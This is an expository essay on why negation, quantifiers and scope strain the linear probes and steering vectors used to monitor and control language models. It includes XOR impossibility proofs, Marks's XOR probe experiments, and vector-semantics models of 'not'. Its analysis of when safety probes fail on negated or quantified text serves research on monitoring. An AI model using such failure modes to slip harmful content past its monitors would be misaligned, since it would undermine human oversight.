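# Negation, quantifiers and scope in the linear directions used for AI safety

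## Directions in a model's activity, and sentences whose safety turns on small words

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its next word from them. Researchers who study how to monitor and control these models often treat each list as a point in a space and look for meaningful directions there. A linear probe measures how far a point lies along a direction, for instance to flag a harmful request. A steering vector moves the point along a direction to change what the model writes. Both operations take little compute, and Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, call probes a standard tool for monitoring models in real time. But whether a sentence is harmful, permitted or true often depends on a "not", an "every" or an "if", and on which other words it governs. The sentences in each row below share nearly all their words.

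| Dangerous to rely on | Safe to rely on |
|---|---|
| Mix the two cleaning liquids. | Do not mix the two cleaning liquids. |
| Not every berry here is poisonous, so help yourself. | None of the berries here is poisonous, so help yourself. |
| Restart the press unless the guard is closed. | Restart the press if the guard is closed. |
| Running a charcoal grill indoors does no harm. | Running a charcoal grill indoors does harm. |
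| These pills are not certain to hurt a child, so leave the lid off. | These pills are certain not to hurt a child, so leave the lid off. |

Anyone who knows English can easily tell the safe sentences from the dangerous ones, but counting alarming words doesn't help. Both sentences in the berry row mention poison. In the grill row, the safe sentence is a warning that explicitly names a harm, while the dangerous one is a reassurance. The two sentences about pills contain exactly the same words.

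Researchers call such items contrast pairs, meaning two sentences that share almost all their words and differ only in the feature being tested. Wu and Wei built six datasets of these pairs, each with up to a million examples, because the vocabulary in many public safety datasets reveals the correct label. A probe can therefore come close to its best score on those datasets with only 32 labelled examples. Wu and Wei also checked for words such as "never" that kept appearing on only one side of the pairs, and used them on the other side in later pairs. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) applies the method to models that take pictures as well as text. In one pair, both prompts include a photograph of a railing at a cliff edge, but one is about standing "behind" the railing and the other is about standing "beyond" it.

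Filters that miss these differences do practical damage. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) traces many wrongly flagged posts to a failure to distinguish using harmful language from mentioning it, as when someone quotes a slur to object to it. Adding "not" can also change models' own moral judgments. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, worded once as "They should" do something and once as "They should not". The verdict on the act should be the same under both wordings, but four small open models endorsed it 24% of the time under the affirmative wording and 77% under the negated one. The second figure is inflated because the scoring treats any disagreement with a prohibition as approval of the act. Human coders found that it overcounts real endorsement by 38%, but they still judged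 the instability genuine.

### The logical terms

Negation turns a claim into its denial, which is true when the claim is false. Removing the "no" from "Running a charcoal grill indoors does no harm" leaves the base proposition, that it does harm. A sentence's polarity is whether it is affirmative or negated in form, regardless of whether it is true. The grill sentence is negated and false. In ordinary language, adding "not" sometimes doesn't produce a denial in this strict sense. Elkins and Chun point out that "they should" and "they should not" are contraries, so both can be false, as when an act is allowed but optional.

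A quantifier is a word or phrase that specifies how many things a claim covers, such as "all", "some", "no" or "exactly two". The claim "not every berry here is poisonous" is true if at least one berry is edible, while "no berry here is poisonous" is true only if all of them are.

The scope of a negation, quantifier or condition is the part of the sentence it applies to. Pills that are "certain not to hurt a child" are harmless, because "not" applies only to the hurting, but pills that are "not certain to hurt a child" may well be dangerous, because "not" applies to the certainty.

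A conditional restricts a claim or an instruction to cases where some condition holds. For example, "Restart the press if the guard is closed" does not permit restarting it with the guard open. "Unless" means "if not", so replacing "if" with "unless" reverses the instruction. Sometimes the condition is not stated in the text. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026), a study of typed commands to industrial controllers, includes seven commands that appear both in its file of harmless commands and in its experiment on machine states. Five of the seven were unsafe in at least one machine state, so analyzing the command alone could not determine whether it was safe to run.

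### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a stored list of numbers, called a vector, for each. In an example from Braun (2025), *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, "cat" becomes token number 1777, whose vector begins with 0.41. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer revises it, partly through attention, which brings in information from other tokens. An activation, written h, is the vector for one token at one layer. In the 7-billion-parameter model that Wu and Wei probed, h has 3,584 entries.

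The embedding lookup gives "bad" the same vector in every sentence, including Braun's example "Not too bad actually". The "not" can change the activation at "bad" only after attention has passed information from the first word to the second.

In most current models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The last token of a sentence is therefore the only one in it with access to the whole sentence, and probes usually take their activation from there. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested which positions matter by copying activations between runs. They ran a model on the true statement that Toronto is in Canada, stored its activations, and inserted them one at a time into a run on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. The model's answer moved towards "TRUE" when they copied activations at the city's name, the statement's last word, the punctuation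 after it, or the very end of the prompt. Marks and Tegmark took the activations at the last word and the punctuation to hold a summary of the whole statement.

### Probes and steering vectors

A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations. A linear probe uses one as a set of weights w:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The dot product w·h multiplies each entry of the activation by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the total, and the function σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1, which serves as a probability. The weights are learned from labelled examples, usually by logistic regression, which adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. A harm probe is a linear probe trained to separate harmful from harmless text or requests.

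There is a simpler way to get a direction. Average the activations of the examples that have the feature, average those that lack it, and subtract:

d = μ⁺ − μ⁻

This is the difference in means. It can serve as a probe, but its commoner use is as a steering vector, added to activations while the model is writing:

h′ = h + αd

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses it. Some researchers also scale the push to the length of h, because the typical size of activations differs greatly between models.

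The direction that detects a feature best can differ from the one that changes it best, as a toy case with two numbers per activation shows. Suppose that naming a hazard adds (1, 0) to the activation and that being an instruction adds (1, 1). A text with hazard strength x and instruction strength y then has the activation (x + y, y). A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers x exactly, because subtracting the second number removes the instruction's share of the first. If instructions are equally common among hazardous and other texts, the difference in means between the two groups points along (1, 0). Used as a probe, this direction returns x + y, which mixes the two features. It is the better direction for steering, though, because adding (1, 0) to an activation raises only the hazard, whereas adding the probe's weights (1, −1) adds two units of hazard and removes one of instruction. *How Many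 Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates the same geometry with other features. Marks and Tegmark had already described the effect in logistic regression, which tilts its weights away from the feature's own direction to avoid interference from a neighbouring feature.

### AUROC

Most of the experiments on probes report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As Google's *Classification* explains, this is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. If two harmful texts have probe scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones have 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless text, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it isn't affected by the constant b or the threshold at which a monitor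 would raise an alarm, although anyone who deploys the probe has to choose a threshold.

An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value near 0 means the probe puts nearly every pair of positive and negative examples in the wrong order. It still separates the two classes, but with the sign reversed, so flipping its predictions makes them nearly perfect.

Suppose a probe scores how dangerous the base proposition is, regardless of whether the sentence contains "not". Its AUROC is 1 on affirmative commands. On negated commands it is 0, because the safe command "Do not mix the two cleaning liquids" gets a high score and the dangerous command "Do not check the gas tap" gets a low one. On an even mixture, the AUROC is 0.5, the same as for a probe that has learned nothing. Results on sentences with "not" are therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter reports affirmative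 and negated sentences separately. Flipping the predictions helps only if someone already knows which sentences are negated.

### What "linearly represented" can mean

The idea that models store concepts as directions goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), it is "not one hypothesis but a family". The statement that a model represents some feature X linearly can make any of these claims:

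- Readout: a linear probe can separate texts with X from texts without it.
- Control: adding a fixed direction to activations changes X in what the model writes, preferably without changing much else.
- Sum: every activation is a total of feature vectors, h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ, where aᵢ is the fixed vector of feature i and zᵢ is how strongly that feature is present.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated the first two readings, which they call measurement and intervention. They added a third about subspaces, that the step from "king" to "queen" runs parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". The sum formula predicts such parallels wherever two words differ in a single feature. They noted that it is not clear in advance how the three readings relate, then proved that all three coincide under a suitable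 way of measuring angles. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that this result covers only the last layer, from which the model directly computes its next word. But probes and steering vectors often work in the middle layers.

The direction that best detects a concept can be worse at steering the model towards it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a continuous series of directions from a statistically adjusted probe to the plain difference in means, and tested each for both probing and steering on three models. They compared pushes that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, so that no direction could seem better just because it disturbed the model more. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with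 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. But when steering towards truthful answers, the best probe had only 21 to 64% of the effect of the difference in means. For sentiment the two steered about equally well, so the size of the gap depends on the concept.

In a starker case from *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which concerns conflicting instructions, steering with the direction that best separated the examples raised the rate of the target behaviour only from 0.132 to 0.156, and also caused refusals and repetition. A direction made by averaging four separate probes raised the rate to 0.530. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) finds that, in the models it examines, steering generally works best at an earlier layer than the one where a probe scores highest. A probe may therefore succeed even if the model doesn't use what the probe detects.

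Successful steering is weak evidence that a direction is a good detector. The difference in means at the bottom of Sadeghi and Becker's range would be a poor detector however well it steered. Steering can also work for reasons unrelated to the direction used. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards admitting ignorance on trivia questions, admissions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the models' wrong answers were unstable, but random directions also raised them, by 1 to 9 points. Braun notes that the same steering vector may help on some inputs and backfire on others, so an average effect can mislead.

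The sum claim describes how the whole activation is built, and it does not imply the other two claims. Garg and colleagues proved this for readout. Suppose a model stores m features, of which at most k are present in any one text. The number of entries an activation needs grows roughly in proportion to k if any decoder is allowed, but roughly with k² if every feature must be readable by a linear probe. A model could therefore satisfy the sum formula and still have too few entries for linear probes to work.

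Steering one concept may also change others. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three concepts represented in two dimensions. They cannot all be at right angles, so moving one moves the others. There may also be more than one valid list of features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) shows that the decomposition into features is unique only under certain conditions, including that few features are active at once and that they occur in rich enough combinations.

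Logical words are especially hard to fit into the sum, because each feature adds the same vector whatever else is in the text, while "not" should reverse the contribution of whatever it governs. A linear code for harm is still possible, since earlier layers could work out that the sentence as a whole is harmful and store that result as one more feature. Experiments are needed to show whether they do.

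The choice of feature can decide the outcome of such an experiment. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Nanda and colleagues of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified discs as black or white were right 62 to 75% of the time, while probes that classified them as the player's own or the opponent's reached 99%. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one description into the other. But the translation flips with every move, much as a "not" flips the meaning of a sentence, and a single weighted sum captured that flip poorly.

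## What a single direction can and cannot compute

A short argument concludes that linear probes must fail on logical words:

1. Some judgments about safety depend on how logical words combine with the content around them.
2. Such combinations are not weighted sums of their parts.
3. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum.
4. So a linear probe cannot make those judgments.

The contrast pairs about cleaning liquids and pills show that some judgments do depend on such combinations. A probe is by definition a weighted sum, which the function σ only rescales. For negation, one can also prove that the combination is not a weighted sum of its parts. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the "parts" in step 2 are pieces of the sentence, such as its base proposition and its "not", while the probe in step 3 adds up entries of an activation. Several layers have usually processed those entries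 before the probe is applied, and the combined result may already be among them.

The argument therefore holds only if the network has not computed the combination before the layer where the probe reads. This depends on the model, the layer and the token, so no theorem about probes can settle it.

### Negation as multiplication

Let a be +1 if a sentence's base proposition is true and −1 if it is false. Let n be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The product a·n is then +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones.

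| Sentence | a | n | a·n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach is poisonous. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Bleach is not poisonous. | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Flour is poisonous. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Flour is not poisonous. | −1 | −1 | +1 |

This function is XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Here the inputs are "the base proposition is true" and "the sentence contains a negation".

Suppose a probe has only a and n to work with, so that its score is w₁a + w₂n + b. Add up the scores of the two true sentences, then those of the two false ones:

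True: (w₁ + w₂ + b) + (−w₁ − w₂ + b) = 2b

False: (w₁ − w₂ + b) + (−w₁ + w₂ + b) = 2b

If both true sentences scored above a threshold and both false ones scored below it, the true pair would have the larger total score. The two totals are equal for any choice of weights, so no such threshold exists.

Activations with more entries don't help by themselves. Suppose h = u(a) + v(n), where the base proposition contributes u(a), the polarity contributes v(n), and each can be any vector with thousands of entries. The two true activations add up to u(+1) + u(−1) + v(+1) + v(−1), and so do the two false ones, so every linear score again gives the two pairs equal totals.

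Such a probe can still get three of the four sentences right. If it accepts a sentence only when a and n are both +1, its one mistake is "Flour is not poisonous". An accuracy of 75% on balanced data is therefore not evidence that a layer holds the combination. The AUROC, however, is always exactly 0.5, even with ties, because the scores of the two true sentences have the same total as those of the two false ones. Either one true sentence scores above both false ones and the other scores below them, or both true sentences score between the false ones.

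### What earlier layers can add

The task becomes trivial if the activation has a third coordinate, (a, n, a·n). The weights (0, 0, 1) then read off the truth value. A network can produce this coordinate with one nonlinear unit. The commonest kind, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, use the fact that ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals "x₁ and x₂" when both inputs are 0 or 1. Let x₁ be 1 if the base proposition is true, and x₂ be 1 if the sentence is negated. The truth value is then

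x₁ + x₂ − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

which is a weighted sum of the two inputs and the output of one unit. A probe placed after that unit can compute it.

Giving every pair of features its own unit would take 499,500 units for 1,000 features. Hänni and colleagues proved that units can be shared. If only a few features are present in any one input, a single layer can make the "and" of every pair linearly readable to within a small error, and the number of units it needs grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of features. They extended the result to small circuits of logical operations. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained toy networks on the same task and found that they learned a different solution, in which every unit contributes to every answer. Newgas notes that the error grows quickly with the number of inputs to each operation, so more complex logic probably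 takes several layers. These small networks with true-or-false inputs make it plausible that a language model could compute such combinations with few units, but they don't show that it has computed the one a safety monitor needs.

Whether a linear probe works also depends on the layer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the truth of a statement becomes linearly readable in early to middle layers and is later either lost or no longer linearly separable, so a probe that fails at one layer may succeed at another. A layer may also hold the information in a form that no linear probe can use. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes probes that predict, before a model starts to answer, whether it will succeed. For the open model GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64 and a small neural network reached 0.76.

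It is also unclear which features are elementary for a network. Since n·n is always 1, multiplying the truth value a·n by the polarity n gives back the base proposition a, so any one of the three is the XOR of the other two. If a layer stores truth and polarity but not the base proposition, a probe for truth succeeds and a probe for the base proposition fails. Something similar happened with the probes for black and white discs in the Othello-playing model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that their early failure left room for a sceptic to say that the model had no real representation of the board.

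### Why no constant vector can negate every sentence

Adding a single steering vector cannot flip the sign of a linear truth probe's score for both true and false sentences, however the vector is scaled. Suppose the probe has weights w and, at some layer, gives true sentences positive scores and false sentences negative ones. Adding a vector v to the activation changes every score by the same amount, w·v, which would have to be negative to flip the positive scores and positive to flip the negative ones.

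A constant vector can change polarity, however, because every affirmative sentence needs the same shift in polarity to become negated. If the three coordinates are the truth of the base proposition, polarity and the truth of the whole sentence, negating "Bleach is poisonous" should take the activation from (1, 1, 1) to (1, −1, −1), a shift of (0, −2, −2). Negating "Flour is poisonous" should take it from (−1, 1, −1) to (−1, −1, 1), a shift of (0, −2, +2). The difference in means between negated and affirmative sentences averages these shifts to (0, −2, 0). Used as a steering vector, it changes a sentence's polarity but not its truth value. Adding it to the bleach sentence gives (1, −1, 1), which would describe a true negated sentence whose base proposition is also true, and no such sentence exists.

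*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) gives a related proof about opposites. If adding a vector v turned "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", adding it twice would return to "big", so v would have to be zero. *Word2vec Conjecture and A Limitative Result* (2020) draws the same conclusion for all relations between words that lead back to the starting word. This proof assumes that adding v leads exactly to the target word, whereas the proof about truth requires only that each sentence end up on the correct side of a threshold.

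Both proofs apply at the layer where the vector is added. If more layers follow, a constant vector can trigger a nonlinear computation in them. For example, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that a single vector, taken from prompts that demonstrate the task, makes a model answer either word of an antonym pair with the other. The vector works best when added in early and middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones, where too few layers remain to carry out the task.

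Negation may be harder to trigger this way. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, extracted such vectors from prompts with ten worked examples and applied them to new sentences without examples. Among sentences that the model had got right with the examples, the two models could still find the negating word in about 80% and 90% of cases with the vector alone, but could identify its scope in only 0 to 50%. Part of the gap may come from the answer format, since most scope tasks require several tokens of output.

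### Quantifiers as thresholds on a count

Most quantifiers over a fixed list of items are easier for a linear probe than "not", although they look more complicated. Suppose a bowl holds m berries, and xᵢ is 1 if berry i is poisonous and 0 if it isn't. The number of poisonous berries, c = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ, is already a weighted sum.

| Claim about the berries | Condition on the count c | Can one threshold decide it? |
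|---|---|---|
| All are poisonous | c ≥ m | Yes |
| Some are poisonous | c ≥ 1 | Yes |
| None are poisonous | c ≤ 0 | Yes |
| At least k are poisonous | c ≥ k | Yes |
| Exactly k are poisonous, with 0 < k < m | c = k | No |

"Exactly k" fails because the count must be neither too low nor too high. Unequal weights for the berries don't rescue it. Take all the bowls with j poisonous berries and average their scores. Each berry is poisonous in a fraction j/m of these bowls, so the average is

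b + (j/m)(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

which rises or falls in a straight line as j increases. A probe for "exactly k" would need an average above its threshold at j = k, and averages at or below the threshold at k − 1 and k + 1. On a straight line the middle value is the mean of its two neighbours, so it can't be higher than both. With two berries and k = 1, the claim is XOR again. "Exactly none" and "exactly all" escape the proof because each has a neighbour on only one side.

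In the table, each quantifier has its own weights and threshold, but a deployed probe uses one set for all sentences. If the berries in each bowl are either all poisonous or all harmless, "all are poisonous" is true of the poisonous bowls and "none are poisonous" is true of the harmless ones, so switching from "all" to "none" has the same effect as adding "not". By the proof for negation, a linear probe that receives the quantifier and the facts as separate contributions can't judge both kinds of sentence, though it could judge either kind alone. All of this assumes that the model has a usable count at the layer in question, which only experiments can establish.

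### Sums that ignore word order

Scope raises a problem that a better readout can't solve. Suppose a system represents a sentence by adding up one fixed vector per word:

v(not) + v(all) + v(are) = v(all) + v(are) + v(not)

"Not all are poisonous" and "all are not poisonous" then have the same vector. If "not" applies to each item separately, the second means that none are poisonous, but English speakers sometimes use the two interchangeably, as in "All that glitters is not gold". The phrases from the earlier pill example, "not certain to hurt a child" and "certain not to hurt a child", don't have this ambiguity, but they also have the same sum. The same is true of "Bleach is poisonous but flour is not" and "Flour is poisonous but bleach is not".

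If two sentences contain the same words in a different order, their word vectors have the same average, so no readout of that average can tell them apart. This differs from XOR, where a nonlinear readout can recover what a linear one misses. Adding a position vector to each word doesn't help, because both sentences contain the same words and the same positions, so their totals still match. To distinguish them, a system has to let a word's contribution depend on its position or on the words around it before the vectors are added. Language models do this with attention, and some theories of meaning do it by treating logical words as matrices or tensors. The limit therefore applies to simple averages of word vectors, not to the activation at the end of a sentence.

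### Marks's experiments with XOR

In 2024, researchers disagreed about whether language models build coordinates like a·n. Rohin Shah had worked on a Google DeepMind study of a method that looks for truth directions without labels. The method sometimes detected an irrelevant word at the end of the prompt, "banana" or "shed", instead. Shah suggested that this happened because the model linearly represented the XOR of that word with another feature of the prompt, and he guessed that models often compute XORs. Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, thought this absurd and ran experiments to refute it, but the results supported Shah.

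Marks used 1,500 statements about the locations of cities, such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand", and 1,500 negated versions. Half of the statements and their negations began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". This gave three yes-or-no features: whether the text began with Alice, whether it contained "not", and whether the statement was true. Marks trained linear probes on 80% of the data, using LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final full stop.

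The most important test was the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not", which is true of Alice's affirmative statements and Bob's negated ones. A linear probe could identify this grouping, even though the model has no apparent use for it. Marks then subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from the activation of each negated statement, and did the same for the affirmative ones. Linear probes could then no longer detect "not" on its own, but they could still read its XOR with Alice and its XOR with truth. Marks also tried random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". In every case, some linear probe classified the XOR perfectly or almost perfectly.

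The important result for negation is the one for the XOR of "contains not" with truth, because this XOR gives the truth value of the base proposition, the statement without "not". In this model, at this token and layer, linear probes could recover polarity, truth and the truth value of the base proposition. The further premise of the sceptical argument was therefore false there, at least for short statements about cities with a plain "not".

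A researcher who looked for the effect in an unnamed in-house model had less success. The test used the XOR of "begins with Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes for the two separate features were right more than 90% of the time, but the best XOR probe reached only 75%, which a probe can achieve with no XOR coordinate. The researcher reported the result with low confidence, but it suggests that the effect isn't universal.

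### Useful computation or interference

Shah offered two kinds of explanation and expected both to be partly right. The first is that XORs are useful. With a, n and a·n all available, later layers can compute any of the 16 yes-or-no functions of a and n as a weighted sum plus a threshold. Without a·n, they can compute only 14 of them this way, all except XOR and its opposite. Shah added that an XOR with "not" might be what a model needs to register the effect of the "not". A model might routinely compute such XORs and use only some of them.

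Marks found usefulness a sensible explanation for why a model would compute XORs involving "not", but pointed out that the XOR of "true" and "banana" has no conceivable use. For usefulness to explain that case too, the model would have to compute XORs indiscriminately, before there is any way to tell which ones it will need.

The second kind of explanation is that XORs arise by accident. Hoagy Cunningham suggested that a model may compute one feature slightly differently when another is present, for instance because the two compete for the same attention. Write the activation as

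h = a·u + n·v + a·n·r

where r is the small, systematic change caused by the interference. Unless r is itself a mixture of u and v, some direction picks out a·n and nothing else. A probe can then read the XOR although the model never had a reason to compute it.

The theory of random networks gives some support to this idea. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the "and" of every pair of features linearly readable, provided few features are present at once. XOR is then linearly readable too, because it equals the sum of the two features minus twice their "and". They suggest this could explain Marks's results.

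Marks had tested a version of this by shuffling the numbers within each of LLaMA's weight matrices. Probes on the shuffled model could still detect Alice and "not" separately, but did no better than the 75% baseline on their XOR, so randomness alone doesn't explain the finding in this architecture. Fabien Roger passed artificial features through ten random layers and found that their XOR became readable only if the input contained many redundant copies of each feature. Trained models often store features redundantly, and the shuffling may have destroyed that redundancy. Marks leaned towards another accidental explanation, that a probe pools faint signals from many useful features that happen to correlate with the XOR, but found it surprising that this would give almost perfect accuracy.

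Perfect probe accuracy shows only that a feature is linearly separable. Hänni and colleagues distinguish this from a stronger property, where a linear probe can recover the feature's value to within a small error on every input. If a feature is only separable, the gap between positive and negative examples can be arbitrarily narrow, and the next layer may be unable to combine the feature with others. Marks's probes establish only separability. To learn whether the model relies on the XOR of truth and "not", someone would have to change that feature and observe the effect on the output.

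### How a feature that never varies can mislead a probe

Marks's main worry was about training. Suppose a probe should detect a feature a, and every training example has the same value of some other feature q, say q = +1. Then a·q equals a throughout the training data, and nothing in the labels tells the two apart. Let the activation contain a along one direction and r·a·q along another, where r is the relative size of the XOR coordinate. Logistic regression with the usual preference for small weights puts weight on both, in the ratio 1 to r. Up to a scale factor, the score is

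a + r²·a·q = a(1 + r²q)

In training, the score is a(1 + r²), and the probe looks excellent. On new data with q = −1, the score becomes a(1 − r²). If the XOR coordinate is as large as the basic one (r = 1), the score is always zero and the probe does no better than chance. If r is greater than 1, the probe labels every example wrongly.

Real probes often still work after changes like this, which Marks found hard to reconcile with the XOR results. Shah answered that basic features are probably more prominent than their XORs. If r = ½, for example, the score shrinks from 1.25a to 0.75a but keeps the correct sign. Marks's data are consistent with this, since "contains not" and "begins with Alice" lay along the first and third largest directions of variation in the activations, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth. Newgas offers a reason from the toy networks, where reading a single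 feature from four groups of units takes weights whose absolute values total 13.3, and reading an XOR takes 26.7. Penalising large weights in a probe therefore usually favours the single feature, although Newgas notes that the preference can reverse under some settings.

They also disagreed about how new the problem was. Shah compared it to agents that train in a game full of monsters, learn to collect shields, and keep collecting them after the monsters are gone. Marks replied that the game involves an ordinary misleading correlation, between shields and high scores during training. Shah thought a and a·q were correlated in the same way. Marks accepted this but thought the remedy would be much harder, because nobody can vary the training data along every logical combination of features. Twenty features form 190 pairs, but more than a million XORs if combinations of any size count. Shah expected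 larger combinations to be rare, since they are less useful and less likely to arise by accident. If so, double negation should be harder to read than single negation, because the truth of a doubly negated sentence is an XOR of three features.

Training data often doesn't vary in polarity. If every training sentence is affirmative, the base proposition a and the truth value a·n are equal, so a probe trained to detect truth may learn either one or a mixture. With n in place of q, the probe's score on negated sentences is a(1 − r²), but their truth value is −a. The probe is therefore right only if r > 1, meaning that the layer stores truth more prominently than the base proposition. Ignoring noise, the AUROC on negated sentences is 1 if r > 1, 0.5 if r = 1 and 0 if r < 1. In Marks's experiments, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, but transfer from affirmative to negated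 statements was much less reliable. For a plain "not", an obvious precaution is to train on both polarities so that the base proposition no longer predicts the label.

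## Theories in which logical words act on vectors

The XOR proof assumed that "not" adds a vector to whatever the rest of the sentence contributes. Formal semantics, the branch of linguistics that translates sentences into logic, instead treats "not" as a function that takes a claim and returns its denial, unlike words such as "bleach" and "poisonous", which have content. "Every" is also a function, which takes two sets, such as the berries and the poisonous things, and returns "true" if the first lies entirely inside the second. Several researchers have applied this idea to vectors, most of them before large language models existed.

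### Words as matrices

A matrix is a table of weights that acts as one of the simplest functions from vectors to vectors. Each entry of the output is a weighted sum of the entries of the input. *Nouns are vectors, adjectives are matrices* (Baroni and Zamparelli, 2010) represents adjectives as matrices. Linguists already had reasons to treat adjectives as functions. A fake gun is not a gun, so "fake gun" can't mean the overlap between guns and fake things. The noun can also change which part of an object an adjective describes, as "red" describes the outside of a Ferrari but the inside of a watermelon.

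Baroni and Zamparelli represented each noun and adjective-noun phrase as a vector of 300 numbers summarising which words occur near it in a corpus of 2.83 billion tokens. For each of 36 adjectives, they fitted a matrix B of 90,000 weights such that p = Bv, where v is the noun's vector and p is the phrase's vector. They tested the matrices by leaving out one phrase at a time and predicting its vector from the others. Over 26,440 phrases, the predictions were better than those from adding the two words' vectors, multiplying them entry by entry, or using a single matrix for all adjectives.

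### Grammar as a wiring plan

An adjective takes one input, but "like" takes two, the person who likes and the person liked. Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark (2010) represented such words as tensors in *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning*. A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of indices; a vector has one and a matrix has two. Their approach is called the categorical model because it uses category theory to match grammar with operations on tensors.

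In this model, a word's grammatical type fixes the shape of its tensor. A noun has type n. A transitive verb has type nʳ s nˡ, which means that it forms a sentence, s, once it has one noun on its left and another on its right. "John likes Mary" reduces to a sentence in two steps:

n (nʳ s nˡ) n → s nˡ n → s

When a noun fills one of a verb's open slots, the model multiplies the noun's entries by the matching entries of the verb's tensor and adds the products. Every complete sentence becomes a vector in the same space, whatever its grammar, so a dot product can compare any two sentences.

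In the simplest version, this space has two coordinates. True is (1, 0) and false is (0, 1). The tensor for "like" contains (1, 0) for each pair of people where the first likes the second, and (0, 1) for every other pair. In "John does not like Mary", "does" passes on the verb's result unchanged, and "not" applies a matrix N that swaps the two entries:

N(t, f) = (f, t)

The same matrix also works for degrees of truth. Suppose liking is three quarters loving and one quarter hating, and John loves Mary. "John likes Mary" is then (¾, ¼), and "John does not like Mary" is (¼, ¾).

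### Four candidates for "not"

The swap matrix acts on truth values, but most vectors for words and sentences also encode a topic. Suppose "poisonous" is (1, 1) and "harmless" is (1, −1), where the first coordinate marks the topic, toxicity, and the second gives the value. "Not" should keep the topic, because "not poisonous" is still about toxicity, and reverse the value. If "not" expresses strict denial, applying it twice should restore the original vector.

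| Operation | "Poisonous" (1, 1) becomes | "Harmless" (1, −1) becomes | Keeps the topic? | Reverses the value? | Undoes itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the constant (0, −2) | (1, −1) | (1, −3) | Yes | Only for "poisonous" | No |
| Reverse the whole vector | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Project out the value direction | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Yes | No, erases it | No |
| Reflect only the value | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

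As with steering vectors and truth, no added constant can reverse the value of both words.

If negation reverses the whole vector, "not poisonous" becomes (−1, −1), which is at right angles to "harmless". The two phrases would then have a similarity of zero, even though they mean nearly the same thing.

Projection removes whatever part of a vector a lies along a direction b:

a NOT b = a − ((a·b)/(b·b)) b

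Widdows developed this operation in *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval* (2003) for tasks such as document search, where someone might want pages about "bass" but not about "fish". Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom point out in *"Not Not Bad" Is Not "Bad"* (2013) that the operation relates two terms, whereas the "not" in "not poisonous" applies to only one. If b is the vector for "poisonous" itself, projecting b out of that vector leaves (0, 0), which has neither topic nor value.

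Only the reflection passes all three tests. It is the swap matrix in different coordinates, because swapping t and f leaves their sum unchanged and reverses their difference. It also provides the multiplication that XOR requires. If "not" selects the reflection and its absence selects the identity matrix, the selected matrix multiplies the value coordinate by −1 or +1, which gives the product a·n.

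### Why "not not bad" is not "bad"

Hermann and colleagues accepted the first two requirements but rejected the third. In ordinary speech, "not bad" is weaker praise than "good", and "not not bad" is a weaker complaint than "bad". They therefore shrink the value as well as reversing it, by a factor μ between 0 and 1:

J(topic, value) = (topic, −μ × value)

If μ = 0.6 and "bad" has a value of −1, then "not bad" has a value of 0.6 and "not not bad" has a value of −0.36. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) likewise notes, citing the linguist Laurence Horn, that "not not x" does not always mean x.

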